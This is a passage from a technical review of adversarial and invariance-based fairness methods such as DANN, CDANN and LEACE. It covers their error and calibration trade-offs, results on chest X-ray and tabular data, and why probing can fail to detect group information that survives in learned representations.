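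CDAN gives the adversary the network's prediction instead of the true outcome, which matters for fairness because the network computes that prediction from Z. The prediction therefore gives no new information to a perfect adversary that already has Z, and the adversary's lowest possible loss is H(A|Z), the same as in DANN. The true outcome can add information because it is not computed from Z. CDAN may still train better than DANN, but its ideal end point is also marginal invariance, which conflicts with accurate prediction when base rates differ.

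CFair, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2019, is much closer to CDANN. *MEDFAIR*, a benchmark of fairness methods for medical imaging (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022), describes it as combining conditional alignment of the representation with a balanced error rate. This rate is the average of the error rates among ill people and among healthy people. If 2 percent of patients have a disease, a model that classifies everyone as healthy has an ordinary error rate of 2 percent but a balanced error rate of 50 percent. CFair thus also changes how much each kind of mistake matters, whereas the CDANN of Li and colleagues keeps the ordinary prediction loss.

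### Why the error rates become equal

Suppose class-conditional invariance holds and the head h receives only Z. Among people with the same outcome, Z has the same distribution in both groups, and so does anything computed from Z. For every threshold t,

P(h(Z) ≥ t | Y = y, A = 1) = P(h(Z) ≥ t | Y = y, A = 2), for y = 1 and y = 0

This is equalized odds. Because it holds at every threshold, the AUROC for the disease is also the same in both groups.

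The proof requires that the head and the threshold do not depend on the group. It does not guarantee good predictions, since a representation that is the same for everyone meets the condition but is useless for prediction.

CDANN's guarantee covers only the outcome used in training, whereas DANN's guarantee of demographic parity covers any later use of Z. Suppose a hospital takes an encoder trained with CDANN to detect enlarged hearts and adds a new head to detect pneumonia. The new head will flag both groups at the same rate among patients with enlarged hearts, and likewise among patients without them, but its error rates for pneumonia can still differ between the groups.

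The condition is also stricter than equalized odds. Parikh and colleagues point out that error rates can be equal across groups at one chosen threshold even if the whole representation is not aligned. If only the final decisions matter, they suggest adjusting the thresholds after training instead.

### What a probe can still find

A representation can satisfy CDANN's target perfectly and still reveal something about the group. Take Z = Y, the perfect diagnosis, and let a probe guess group 2 for ill people and group 1 for healthy people. To find its AUROC, draw one person at random from each group. The probe ranks the pair correctly if the person from group 2 is ill and the person from group 1 is healthy, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If both are ill or both are healthy, the scores tie, with probability 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.44, and a tie counts as half:

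AUROC = 0.48 + 0.44/2 = 0.70

For any two base rates, with π₂ the higher, the same calculation gives

AUROC = ½ + ½(π₂ − π₁)

This formula extends to imperfect predictors. If class-conditional invariance holds and the best score computed from Z detects the disease with an AUROC of α, the best probe for the group has an AUROC of

½ + (π₂ − π₁)(α − ½)

The best group probe ranks people in the same order as the best disease score, because the only information about group is how likely a person is to be ill. In the example, a disease AUROC of 0.85 therefore gives a group AUROC of 0.64.

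To test whether CDANN has worked, one should run the probe separately among ill people and among healthy people, where it should do no better than guessing. A score above 0.5 on the whole population is not evidence that CDANN has failed. Parikh and colleagues report both kinds of probe for this reason.

The formula also shows that a diagnosis can explain little of the group information in ordinary models. If the base rates are 5 and 7 percent, even a perfect diagnosis predicts the group with an AUROC of only 0.51. An AUROC of 0.86, which Banerjee and colleagues found for Black patients, would require base rates that differ by 72 percentage points. Their network detected several diseases at once, which could reveal more about race than a single disease would, but in the team's later work, disease labels alone predicted race with an AUROC of at most 0.61. Most of the racial information in the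 network was therefore probably unnecessary for its task.

### When base rates change

The distribution of Z in a group is a mixture of its distributions among ill and healthy people:

P(Z | A = a) = πₐ P(Z | Y = 1, A = a) + (1 − πₐ) P(Z | Y = 0, A = a)

Suppose a hospital uses a fixed model while the base rates πₐ change, but ill and healthy people in each group still resemble their counterparts in the training data. Each group's distribution of representations within each outcome class then stays the same, and only the proportions of the two classes change. If these distributions were equal across groups before the change, they remain equal, so class-conditional invariance still holds. Marginal invariance depends on the groups' mixtures of the two distributions matching at the old proportions, so the change generally breaks it.

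The table compares two models whose Z is a single bit, 1 for people the model flags and 0 for everyone else. The first satisfies marginal invariance in the original population, where it flags 40 percent of each group. The second satisfies class-conditional invariance.

| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Flagged at base rates of 20% and 60% | Flagged when both base rates are 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
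| Marginal, group 1 | 100% | 25% | 40% | 55% |
| Marginal, group 2 | 67% | 0% | 40% | 27% |
| Conditional, group 1 | 80% | 10% | 24% | 38% |
| Conditional, group 2 | 80% | 10% | 52% | 38% |

When illness becomes equally common in both groups, the marginal model starts to flag them at very different rates. It had flagged both groups at the same rate by raising false alarms in group 1 and missing ill people in group 2, and it continues to make both errors. The conditional model's error rates stay equal across the groups, so it now flags both at the same rate.

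Parikh and colleagues found the same pattern with a non-adversarial method that they trained separately for each target. The groups had equal base rates in the training data, but the researchers made the rates increasingly different in the test data by removing up to 75 percent of the positive cases from one group. Under marginal alignment, the demographic parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. Under conditional alignment, the equalized odds gap changed little, from 0.05 to 0.03, while the parity gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32, as it should when the groups really differ.

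The guarantee covers error rates but not how likely a person with a given score is to be ill. In the table, two thirds of the people the conditional model flags in group 1 are ill at the original base rate, and 84 percent are at the new one. The guarantee also depends on ill people continuing to look the same, which often fails when a model moves to another hospital with different scanners or sicker patients. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) gives two counterexamples to the idea that class-conditional invariance is enough to generalise to new domains. In one, a predictor with this invariance still fails to generalise to the target domain.

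### Patients with the same label but different severity

A label such as "enlarged heart" covers both mild and severe cases. If one group's patients tend to be sicker, severity helps predict group even among patients with the same label, so CDANN pushes the encoder to remove information about severity.

Suppose 80 percent of the ill people in group 1 have severe disease, compared with 40 percent in group 2. A model that detects every severe case and half of the mild ones in each group misses 10 percent of the ill people in group 1 and 30 percent in group 2. This model treats equally sick patients alike, but it violates equalized odds, and CDANN would penalise it.

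CDANN requires the encoder to give the two groups of ill people the same distribution of Z. Suppose Z can be "high" or "low" for ill people, and the encoder makes it high for 60 percent of them in each group. In group 1, 120 of the 160 severe cases get the high value, and the other 40 get the low value along with the mild cases. In group 2, all 240 severe cases and 120 mild cases get the high value. A high value therefore always means severe disease in group 1, but in group 2 it means mild disease a third of the time. The encoder never receives A, but it can do this using whatever in the image reveals the group.

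Parikh and colleagues raise this as a general objection to class-conditional invariance, which they say can hide real differences in how a disease presents and lead a model to treat similar patients differently. The encoder could instead drop severity from Z, but then the model could not give higher scores to patients with the most obvious disease. If the data record severity, the adversary could compare only patients with the same severity, though this leaves fewer people in each comparison. Parikh and colleagues also mention weaker requirements, such as giving the groups the same average score within each outcome instead of the same full distribution.

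### Wrong labels and small strata

CDANN's adversary compares people with the same recorded outcome, which may be wrong. Label errors therefore affect which people it compares, as well as the prediction head. In DANN, they affect only the prediction head, because the adversary never uses the outcome.

Suppose doctors recorded 50 of the 200 ill people in group 1 as healthy but made no mistakes in group 2. A perfect detector would flag these 50 people, so its false positive rate according to the records would be 5.9 percent in group 1 and zero in group 2. Among people recorded as healthy, everyone with a positive result would be in group 1. The encoder could hide group membership by missing the 50 people again, or by raising false alarms among healthy people in group 2. Standard training also learns from the wrong labels, but CDANN adds to the pressure to repeat the doctors' mistakes. The problem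 is realistic, as Zong and colleagues cite evidence that labels in CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, are much noisier for some subgroups than for others.

CDANN also needs enough people in every combination of group and outcome. In the version of MIMIC-CXR that Yang and colleagues used, 3.1 percent of the 357,167 images came from Asian patients, and 3.4 percent of all images showed a collapsed lung. If the condition is as common among Asian patients as overall, only about 380 images show an Asian patient with a collapsed lung. About one in 15 random batches of 64 images would include such an image. Dividing the patients by sex as well would roughly halve the number of images in each combination.

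With few examples, the adversary can memorise individual patients, and the encoder then learns to hide those patients instead of the group. Reweighting makes each rare case count for more but adds no information. In the experiments of Parikh and colleagues, conditional alignment reduced the equalized odds gap in four of five tabular datasets. In the fifth, on crime in US communities, one stratum had fewer than 80 rows, and the gap rose from 0.20 to 0.28.

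## What removal costs in accuracy and calibration

When base rates differ between groups, even a perfect predictor violates demographic parity. A DANN that reaches its target must therefore make mistakes, and the base rates alone determine the minimum. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under demographic parity the error rates of two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates:

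e₁ + e₂ ≥ |π₁ − π₂|

Here eₐ is the share of group a that the model misclassifies. Parikh and colleagues cite *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2019) for the same bound.

### Deriving the floor

Let sₐ be the share of group a that the model flags. False alarms raise this share above the base rate and missed cases lower it, so the distance between the two cannot exceed the share of false alarms plus the share of missed cases. That sum is the error rate:

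|sₐ − πₐ| ≤ eₐ

Under demographic parity, both groups have the same flagged share s. The distance between the two base rates is at most the distance from π₁ to s plus the distance from s to π₂:

|π₁ − π₂| ≤ |π₁ − s| + |s − π₂| ≤ e₁ + e₂

The proof holds for any network, any amount of data and any image quality. In the example with base rates of 20 and 60 percent, the two groups' error rates sum to at least 40 percent. The groups are equally large, so the overall error rate is at least 20 percent and accuracy is at most 80 percent, even if the X-ray fully determines whether a patient has the disease.

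The table gives three ways to reach 80 percent.

| Flagged in each group | Errors in group 1 | Errors in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 400 of 600 ill people missed (67%) |
| 40% | 200 of 800 healthy people flagged (25%) | 200 of 600 ill people missed (33%) |
| 60% | 400 of 800 healthy people flagged (50%) | None |

All three violate equalized odds. The middle row is the marginal model from the previous section. Its error rate is 20 percent in both groups, so an auditor who compared only accuracy would find no gap.

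Each of these models also has to distinguish between the groups. The model in the middle row flags some healthy people in group 1 but none in group 2, although they all have the same diagnosis. Parikh and colleagues object to this unequal treatment under both marginal invariance and CDANN's target. An encoder given only the diagnosis could achieve parity only by flagging ill and healthy people at the same rate. The best such model flags nobody and is 60 percent accurate.

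The bound gives both groups' error rates equal weight, whatever the groups' sizes. Suppose group 2 made up only 5 percent of patients. A model could then diagnose group 1 perfectly, misdiagnose 40 percent of group 2, and still have an overall accuracy of 98 percent. Zhao and Gordon point out that at least one group always has an error rate of at least half the base-rate difference, which is 20 percent here.

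The journal version, *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2022), shows that the bound is tight. It constructs the most accurate classifier that satisfies parity, assuming the best classifiers without the parity requirement are already known. With more than two groups, the bound has no simple formula but can be computed with linear programming.

### Approximate parity

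Training rarely achieves exact parity. If the flagged shares differ by a parity gap Δ, the same argument gives

e₁ + e₂ ≥ |π₁ − π₂| − Δ

In the example, a parity gap of 10 points lowers the floor to 0.30 and raises the maximum accuracy to 85 percent. A gap of 40 points removes the floor, because a perfect predictor has that gap. The best adversary's score, as Madras and colleagues defined it, is never smaller than the parity gap, so it can replace Δ in the formula. If the best adversary scores 0.3, the errors must sum to at least 0.10.

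Zhao and Gordon tested this on Adult, a dataset of 1994 US census records, by predicting whether people earned more than $50,000 while hiding their sex. They trained a network with an adversary on its last hidden layer and varied only the adversary weight. The base rates were 31.0 percent for men and 11.3 percent for women, a difference of 0.197. The last column below subtracts the parity gap from this difference.

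| Adversary weight | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Parity gap | Floor on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

Errors rose as the parity gap shrank. The bound does not explain this rise, although Zhao and Gordon consider it consistent with their theory. Errors under standard training already summed to 0.275, well above the 0.197 that exact parity would require, so the bound did not imply any further loss. A weight of 5 removed most of the parity gap and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Raising the weight to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points but reduced the gap by only 0.4 points. This additional loss seems to come from training too hard against the adversary rather than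 from parity itself.

The bound thus matters most when a model is already accurate and the base rates are far apart. On a difficult task with similar base rates, the model may make more errors than the bound requires even without an adversary. Parity will still reduce accuracy if it changes the decisions of the best possible predictor, but the base rates don't determine by how much.

Zhao and Gordon also proved that if outcomes are nearly predictable and the best decision rule is similar in both groups, a representation that hides the group must give both groups similar error rates. On the Adult dataset, the adversary narrowed the gap in error rates only slightly, from 11.5 points to 10.6 at adversary weights of 1 and 5, and to 11.2 at a weight of 50.

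### Why CDANN has no such floor

A perfect diagnosis satisfies class-conditional invariance and makes no errors, so CDANN's target cannot impose a minimum error above zero. The relaxed bound shows how the floor disappears. If both groups have a true positive rate of t and a false positive rate of f, the parity gap is

Δ = |t − f| × |π₁ − π₂|

and the bound becomes

e₁ + e₂ ≥ |π₁ − π₂| × (1 − |t − f|)

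As predictions improve, t approaches 1, f approaches 0 and the floor falls to zero. The conditional model in the previous section had t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, which give a parity gap of 28 points and a floor of 0.12. Its errors sum to 0.28, but a better model could reduce them without giving up equalized odds.

Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) introduced CFair in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* and proved that, under class-conditional invariance, the parity gap is never larger than a perfect predictor's. They add that a low lower bound on error does not guarantee a low error. In their experiments, CFair offered a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than existing methods on balanced data. On an imbalanced dataset, it was the only method that equalised accuracy between groups, but it did so by reducing overall accuracy. Some of that loss may come from CFair's use of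 the balanced error rate rather than from removing group information.

### The cost in calibration

CDANN avoids the floor but, like any method that aims for equalized odds at every threshold, it conflicts with calibration within groups unless prediction is perfect. The odds of disease are the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it. For a person in group a with score r, Bayes' rule gives

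odds of disease = πₐ/(1 − πₐ) × P(R = r | Y = 1, A = a)/P(R = r | Y = 0, A = a)

Class-conditional invariance makes the likelihood ratio at any given score the same in both groups. The prior odds of disease depend on the base rate and are 0.25 in group 1 and 1.5 in group 2. At any given score, the odds of disease are therefore six times as high in group 2. A score that corresponds to a 30 percent risk in group 1 corresponds to a 72 percent risk in group 2, so no single risk estimate can be correct for both groups.

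DANN does worse. The next table compares the marginal and conditional one-bit models from the previous section. In each model, a person's score is the share of people with the same bit who are ill.

| | Score | Actually ill in group 1 | Actually ill in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal model, flagged | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Marginal model, not flagged | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| Conditional model, flagged | 84% | 67% | 92% |
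| Conditional model, not flagged | 13% | 5% | 25% |

The marginal model's average score is 40 percent in both groups, which overestimates the risk in group 1 and underestimates it in group 2 by 20 points each. The conditional model's averages are 30 percent in group 1 and 50 percent in group 2, so its errors are in the same directions but only 10 points each.

The calibration gap is the difference between the two groups' values of base rate minus average score. Under marginal invariance, both groups have the same average score, so the calibration gap always equals the difference in their base rates.

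A hospital that knows each patient's group could correct the conditional model's scores with the odds formula. But the correction requires the group information that the method was supposed to make unnecessary, and a single threshold on the corrected scores would generally no longer give the groups equal error rates. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) discusses the same conflict between class-conditional invariance and calibration. Researchers disagree about how much the conflict matters, and Parikh and colleagues mention recent work that questions whether losing calibration within groups is a problem.

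### Measuring the costs

Parikh and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy and calibration on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. The tabular tasks were to predict income in Adult, high-level occupation in a Dutch census, violent crime in US communities, credit default in Taiwan, and reoffending in the COMPAS data. The X-ray tasks, using CheXpert, were to detect an enlarged heart and to detect edema (fluid in the lungs). The sensitive attribute was sex in most cases, but it was race in COMPAS and, in the crime data, whether a community's share of Black residents was above the median.

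The main results come from normalizing flows rather than DANN or CDANN. Normalizing flows are reversible transformations whose effect on a probability distribution can be calculated, so they make it possible to measure the difference between the groups' distributions directly and reduce it without training an adversary to find it. The results therefore show how achieving marginal or class-conditional invariance affects accuracy and calibration, and they apply to adversarial training only to the extent that it achieves that invariance.

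The team varied the base rates by removing positive cases from one group. They compared equalised base rates, the original rates, and two versions with 50 and 75 percent of that group's positive cases removed. The figures below are for the 50 percent version of the Dutch census, averaged over three training runs. In its training data, 20 percent of women and 62 percent of men had a high-level occupation, compared with 33 and 63 percent in the original data.

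| | Standard training | Marginal invariance | Class-conditional invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for occupation | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 64% | 81% |
| Decodability of sex | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Decodability among people with the same outcome | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Parity gap | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Calibration gap | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

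Marginal training almost eliminated the parity gap, but it nearly halved the model's advantage over guessing and made the equalized odds gap six times as large. It also made sex slightly easier to detect among people with the same outcome, as expected of a model that equalizes the groups by making different mistakes in each. Conditional training preserved most of the AUROC. The remaining decodability of sex, 0.68, is close to the 0.66 that the formula in the previous section gives for a model with this AUROC and perfect class-conditional invariance.

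Across the five tabular datasets, marginal training reduced the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19, and conditional training reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. Each met its target only approximately. Parikh and colleagues also compared the summed errors in each of the 2,040 tabular evaluations with the base-rate bound and found none below it. This checks the code more than the theorem, because the bound holds for any set of predictions.

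Marginal training lost considerably more accuracy than the lower bound on error requires. On the Dutch census with its original base rates, the groups' errors summed to 0.70, while the bound was about 0.29. Part of the excess comes from aligning the whole representation. When the researchers aligned only the risk score on the altered Dutch data, they obtained the same parity gap with an AUROC of 0.81 instead of 0.71, but the equalized odds gap (0.26) and the calibration gap (0.44) remained large. A team that wants parity for a single decision can therefore lose less accuracy by aligning only the score, but it gives up the guarantee for later uses of Z.

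The paper contains conflicting figures for conditional training. The Dutch figures above come from its main results, which agree with its separate analyses of probes and thresholds. The main results give equalized odds gaps of 0.08 on Adult, 0.04 on COMPAS and 0.03 on the Dutch census, but the individual training runs listed in the paper average 0.43, 0.12 and 0.06. Standard training had gaps of 0.28, 0.15 and 0.05. If the individual runs are correct, conditional training clearly reduced the gap only on COMPAS, made it much worse on Adult, and lowered AUROC by 0.03 to 0.05. It would still have lowered AUROC less than marginal training did, but the evidence that it reduces the gap on tabular data would be weak.

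### Smaller losses on X-rays

On the X-rays, the team removed half of the positive images of women. In the test data, edema then appeared in 20.5 percent of women's images and 30.9 percent of men's, and an enlarged heart in 8.5 and 16.0 percent. These are the results at the strongest setting:

| | AUROC for the disease | Decodability of sex | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
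| Edema, standard | 0.839 | 0.98 | 0.147 | 0.102 | 0.013 |
| Edema, marginal | 0.830 | 0.62 | 0.009 | 0.048 | 0.101 |
| Edema, conditional | 0.834 | 0.60 | 0.054 | 0.016 | 0.072 |
| Enlarged heart, standard | 0.848 | 0.98 | 0.130 | 0.092 | 0.013 |
| Enlarged heart, marginal | 0.840 | 0.64 | 0.005 | 0.051 | 0.070 |
| Enlarged heart, conditional | 0.844 | 0.62 | 0.036 | 0.014 | 0.052 |

Neither kind of invariance reduced the AUROC by more than 0.01. The researchers rejected any version of a model that kept less than 90 percent of the standard AUROC, but the losses were much smaller than this limit allowed. One likely reason for the small losses is that the base rates differed by only 7 to 10 points. Another is that the invariance was incomplete, since the probes could still predict sex better than chance.

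Marginal training also reduced the equalized odds gap here, and a moderate setting worked better than the strongest one. At about half strength, the gap was 0.019 for edema and 0.010 for an enlarged heart, with AUROCs of 0.835 and 0.845. A plausible explanation is that the standard models exaggerated the real difference between the sexes. The formula for CDANN's parity gap supports this. At an AUROC of 0.84, a typical model's true positive rate is about 50 points above its false positive rate, so equal error rates for edema would imply a parity gap of about 5 points, while standard training had a gap of almost 15. Weak alignment brings the gap closer to 5, but stronger alignment pushes it below 5 towards zero, which makes the error rates unequal in the other direction.

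Partial alignment did not help in the same way on the tabular data. On the Dutch census, the equalized odds gap stayed level when alignment was weak and rose as it got stronger. On Adult, the gap was larger than the standard model's at every setting.

Parikh and colleagues conclude that models should encode group information only to the extent necessary for accurate, robust and fair prediction. They suggest that earlier studies may have found benefits from invariance because they removed only part of the group information. The X-ray results are consistent with this, but they come from two tasks on one image dataset, with artificially altered base rates.

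### Calibration in the same experiments

Under marginal training, the calibration gap almost equaled the difference in base rates, as the theory predicts. The gap was 0.101 for edema and 0.070 for an enlarged heart, and the base rates differed by 0.104 and 0.075. For edema, the marginal model overestimated women's risk by an average of 7 points and underestimated men's by 3. The conditional model's errors were 5 and 2 points. On the tabular data, marginal training also increased the difference between groups in the share of positive predictions that were correct, for example from 0.18 to 0.49 on Adult.

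Standard models were well calibrated within groups only where a probe could identify the group accurately. The calibration gap was about 0.01 on Adult, where the probe identified sex with an AUROC of 0.93, and similarly small on the X-rays, where the AUROC was 0.98. On the Dutch census and the crime data, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79, the gaps were 0.22 and 0.23. The standard Dutch model overestimated women's chance of a high-level job by an average of 12 percentage points. This pattern matches the condition that Barocas and colleagues attach to calibration, and it means that some of the group information in a standard model helps keep its scores accurate for each group.

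Changing base rates also damage calibration. In the previous section's test, the calibration gap grew for every method, including standard training. Suppose a disease's base rate in a group falls from 60 to 40 percent, while ill and healthy people look the same as before. The odds of disease at every score fall by a factor of 2.25, so a score of 30 percent now corresponds to a risk of about 16 percent. Hiding the group does not prevent this, because the score still reflects the base rates in the training data.

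A gap may also be small because the model has stopped making useful predictions. The Adult model with marginal invariance had an equalized odds gap of 0.40 at the threshold chosen to balance the two kinds of error. At the default threshold of 0.5, the gap was 0.06 and accuracy rose to 78 percent, but the model flagged few people, and flagging nobody would have been about as accurate.

### The adversarial results

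Parikh and colleagues first tried adversarial training on the X-rays, with eight adversary weights and five training runs each. It did not remove sex from the representation. The reported AUROCs for disease and for the probes were as follows:

| | AUROC for the disease | Decodability of sex | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema, DANN | 0.842 | 0.95 | 0.069 | 0.033 |
| Edema, CDANN | 0.845 | 0.95 | 0.111 | 0.074 |
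| Enlarged heart, DANN | 0.842 | 0.95 | 0.054 | 0.037 |
| Enlarged heart, CDANN | 0.843 | 0.94 | 0.105 | 0.078 |

These models lost almost no AUROC, but they also removed very little group information. Their fairness gaps were still smaller than those of the standard models in the flow experiments, though the two sets of models may not be strictly comparable. DANN even had a smaller equalized odds gap than CDANN, although their targets imply the opposite. The gaps therefore cannot be evidence that either method reached its target. Parikh and colleagues warn that fairness gaps can also shrink, sometimes to zero, because diagnosis itself gets worse.

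A smaller exploratory study of edema, with one training run for each of 51 settings, aimed to find methods that did remove the information. Standard training had an AUROC of 0.84. Obliviator brought the probes to chance but reduced the AUROC to between 0.75 and 0.76. Penalties on statistical differences between the groups brought some probes close to chance and reduced the AUROC to between 0.77 and 0.82. Hiding sex only in the final score reduced the AUROC less, to about 0.83, and left the rest of the network unchanged.

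### If the recorded outcomes are wrong

These losses in accuracy and calibration are all measured against recorded outcomes. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* notes that differences in base rates between groups may be an artefact of biased data collection. If so, some of the apparent loss of accuracy may not be real.

Suppose the disease in the two-group example is actually equally common, with 400 ill people in each group. Doctors missed half of the cases in group 1 and recorded only 200. In group 2, they recorded all 400 cases but also misdiagnosed 200 healthy people as ill. The recorded base rates are still 20 and 60 percent.

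A model that detects the real disease perfectly flags 400 people in each group. Measured against the records, it has a false positive rate of 25 percent in group 1, a false negative rate of 33 percent in group 2, and an accuracy of 80 percent. These figures match the middle row of the first table, where the model actually raised false alarms in one group and missed ill people in the other. Someone with only the recorded data could not distinguish the two models. With the true outcomes, the base-rate difference and the floor are both zero.

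This reply to the bound is persuasive only if there is reason to think the true base rates are closer together than the recorded ones. Even then, parity determines how many people a model flags in each group, not which people. DANN might find the 200 missed patients in group 1 if they resemble the patients doctors diagnosed, but it could equally flag 200 healthy people.

A hospital could check the recorded base rates of 20 and 60 percent by re-examining a random sample of patients from each group with a more reliable test. If the rates are correct, a model with parity that flags 40 percent of each group would miss at least 200 of the 600 ill people in group 2.

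## How much group information survives adversarial training

In Parikh and colleagues' X-ray experiments, newly trained probes still identified patients' sex with an AUROC of about 0.95 after adversarial training. The adversary's score cannot rule out a result like this, because the adversary can do no better than guessing, as theory predicts at the end of training, while Z still reveals the group.

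### Why an adversary at chance proves little

An adversary can detect only the patterns it can represent. Suppose Z is a single number that is 0 for everyone in group 1, and is −1 for half of group 2 and 1 for the other half. The average is 0 in both groups, so a linear adversary trained with cross-entropy learns to give everyone the same probability of being in group 2. But a probe that squares Z identifies everyone's group correctly.

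A more powerful adversary can also fail, because the encoder keeps changing while the adversary learns. In the earlier two-weight example, the encoder made the adversary fail just by reversing the sign of the group cue. A probe trained on the frozen encoder would learn the new sign. The adversarial term in the encoder's loss measures only how well that one adversary predicts group with its current weights.

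By the entropy identity behind DANN, the expected loss of any adversary or probe on new data gives only a lower limit on the surviving information:

I(Z;A) ≥ H(A) − loss

With two groups of equal size, H(A) is 1 bit. If the adversary's loss is 1 bit, we can therefore conclude only that at least 0 bits of group information survive, which is always true. If a fresh probe reaches a loss of 0.8 bits, at least 0.2 bits survive. A better probe may raise this figure, but no probe can set an upper limit.

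### Probing a frozen encoder

A proper test discards the adversary and tries several probes:

1. Freeze the encoder and compute Z for people it did not see in training.
2. Divide these people into three parts, for training, selecting and testing probes, and keep all images of one person in the same part.
3. Train different kinds of probe, such as logistic regression (which is linear), boosted decision trees and neural networks, each from several random starting points.
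4. Choose the best probe on the selection part and report its AUROC on the test part, with a confidence interval.
5. Repeat the test with shuffled group labels, to see what chance looks like in a sample of this size, and with a standard encoder, to see how much the method removed.
6. Repeat it separately among people with each outcome.

Tang, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) show in *FairNVT* why one kind of probe is not enough. Their method, which uses no adversary, splits the representation into a task part and a sensitive-attribute part, then adds random noise to the second. They tested it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with smiling as the outcome and gender as the sensitive attribute. A neural network probe predicted gender correctly for 52.1 percent of the images, and one with ten hidden layers for 52.4 percent. But averaging 50 noisy versions of the sensitive part for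 each image cancelled out the noise and raised accuracy to 92.5 percent.

Even without averaging, the probe's score of 52.1 percent understated how much group information the representation contained. A probe that received only the task part scored 68.3 percent. The full representation contains that part unchanged, so a probe on the full representation could have done equally well by ignoring the noise. The probe failed to do this, and making the network deeper did not fix the problem.

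### Early evidence from text

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained text classifiers with an adversary that tried to predict the writers' demographic attributes. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance during training, but a new classifier trained on the finished representation still recovered substantial information about those attributes.

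In a supplement, Elazar and Goldberg argue that a classifier in their set-up satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds if its representation does not reveal the attribute. This does not hold in general, because a useful classifier cannot satisfy both criteria when base rates differ between groups.

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) re-examined the finding. The original study had tested its probe on held-out examples from the same data sample it was trained on. The probe did poorly on new samples from the same source and on text from other sources, which suggests that it relied on correlations peculiar to the original sample. A probe trained on a network without an adversary did not generalize to new samples either.

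This weakens the claim that the debiased network still held general information about demographics, but it doesn't show that the adversary removed any. A probe that fails at a second hospital may have learned patterns specific to the first, and another probe trained on the second hospital's own patients might still predict group membership from the network's representations.

Moyer and colleagues did without an adversary in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*. Their starting point is that the encoder computes Z from X alone, so

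I(Z;A) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|A)

The first term is everything Z retains about the input, and the second is what it retains beyond the group. Training penalises the first and rewards the second, the latter by training a decoder to reconstruct X from Z and A. Because the decoder already receives A, storing it in Z doesn't improve the reconstruction. The encoder and decoder work towards the same goal, so the encoder doesn't have to train against a changing adversary, and the method matched or outperformed adversarial ones in the team's experiments. However, the bound being minimised contains a constant, H(X|A), that is generally unknown for real data. A low training loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the group information is gone, and the representation still has to be probed.

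Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues tested such methods on a much larger scale in their 2024 review, *10 Years of Fair Representations*. They fitted about 225,000 models and searched the representations for sensitive information with automated machine learning, software that tries many kinds of classifier. They concluded that deterministic encoders whose outputs are not rounded have serious trouble removing information. Such an encoder can in principle keep information in very small differences between output values, where a weak probe will miss it.

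### Recent results with gradient reversal

The tabular model of Kenfack and colleagues is one of the more successful recent cases. They probed its representations on one task, predicting income in Alabama, and averaged the results over sex, race and age. Probes predicted the sensitive attribute with an AUROC of 0.783 from the raw data, 0.746 from the same kind of model trained without an adversary, and 0.542 from the model with an adversary weight of 25. A model with an adversary weight of 0.7 kept most of the information about income, with an AUROC of 0.805 compared with 0.834 from the raw data.

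The model with the weight of 25 was also the least accurate, averaging 68.8 percent over the 120 census tasks, compared with 72.9 percent at a weight of 0.7. The paper describes the probe as linear in one place and as boosted decision trees in another, and results from a linear probe would be much weaker evidence of removal. The probe score is also an average over three attributes, so it may hide a higher score for one of them. Kenfack and colleagues define a fair representation as one with class-conditional invariance, but they probed only the whole population, which does not test that definition.

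Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity while hiding the animal's sex, the tissue, the measuring platform and the dataset. Logistic regression on the frozen representation still recovered a considerable amount of information about these attributes, even though the adversary's loss had risen and then levelled off, an apparent sign of success. The regression's accuracy mostly fell as the adversary weight increased, though not steadily.

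They suggest that the adversary may have been too limited, or that some attributes were correlated with age. Limited capacity is probably not the whole explanation, because the adversary was a neural network with hidden layers and took five training steps for every two the encoder took. A much simpler probe still found information that the adversary had apparently missed, as one would expect if the adversary could not keep up with changes in the encoder during training.

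### Erasing linear information after training

The main alternative to adversarial training is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023. It changes a finished representation with a single formula, without retraining the encoder:

1. Rescale Z so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated.
2. Find the direction in which the groups' averages differ.
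3. Set everyone's position along that direction to the overall average.
4. Undo the rescaling.

In symbols,

Z′ = Z − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (Z − μ)

where μ is the average of Z, Σ is its covariance matrix and P picks out the direction found in step 2. With two groups, LEACE removes one direction out of, say, 768. Among all linear maps with a constant shift that make the groups' averages equal, it changes Z the least.

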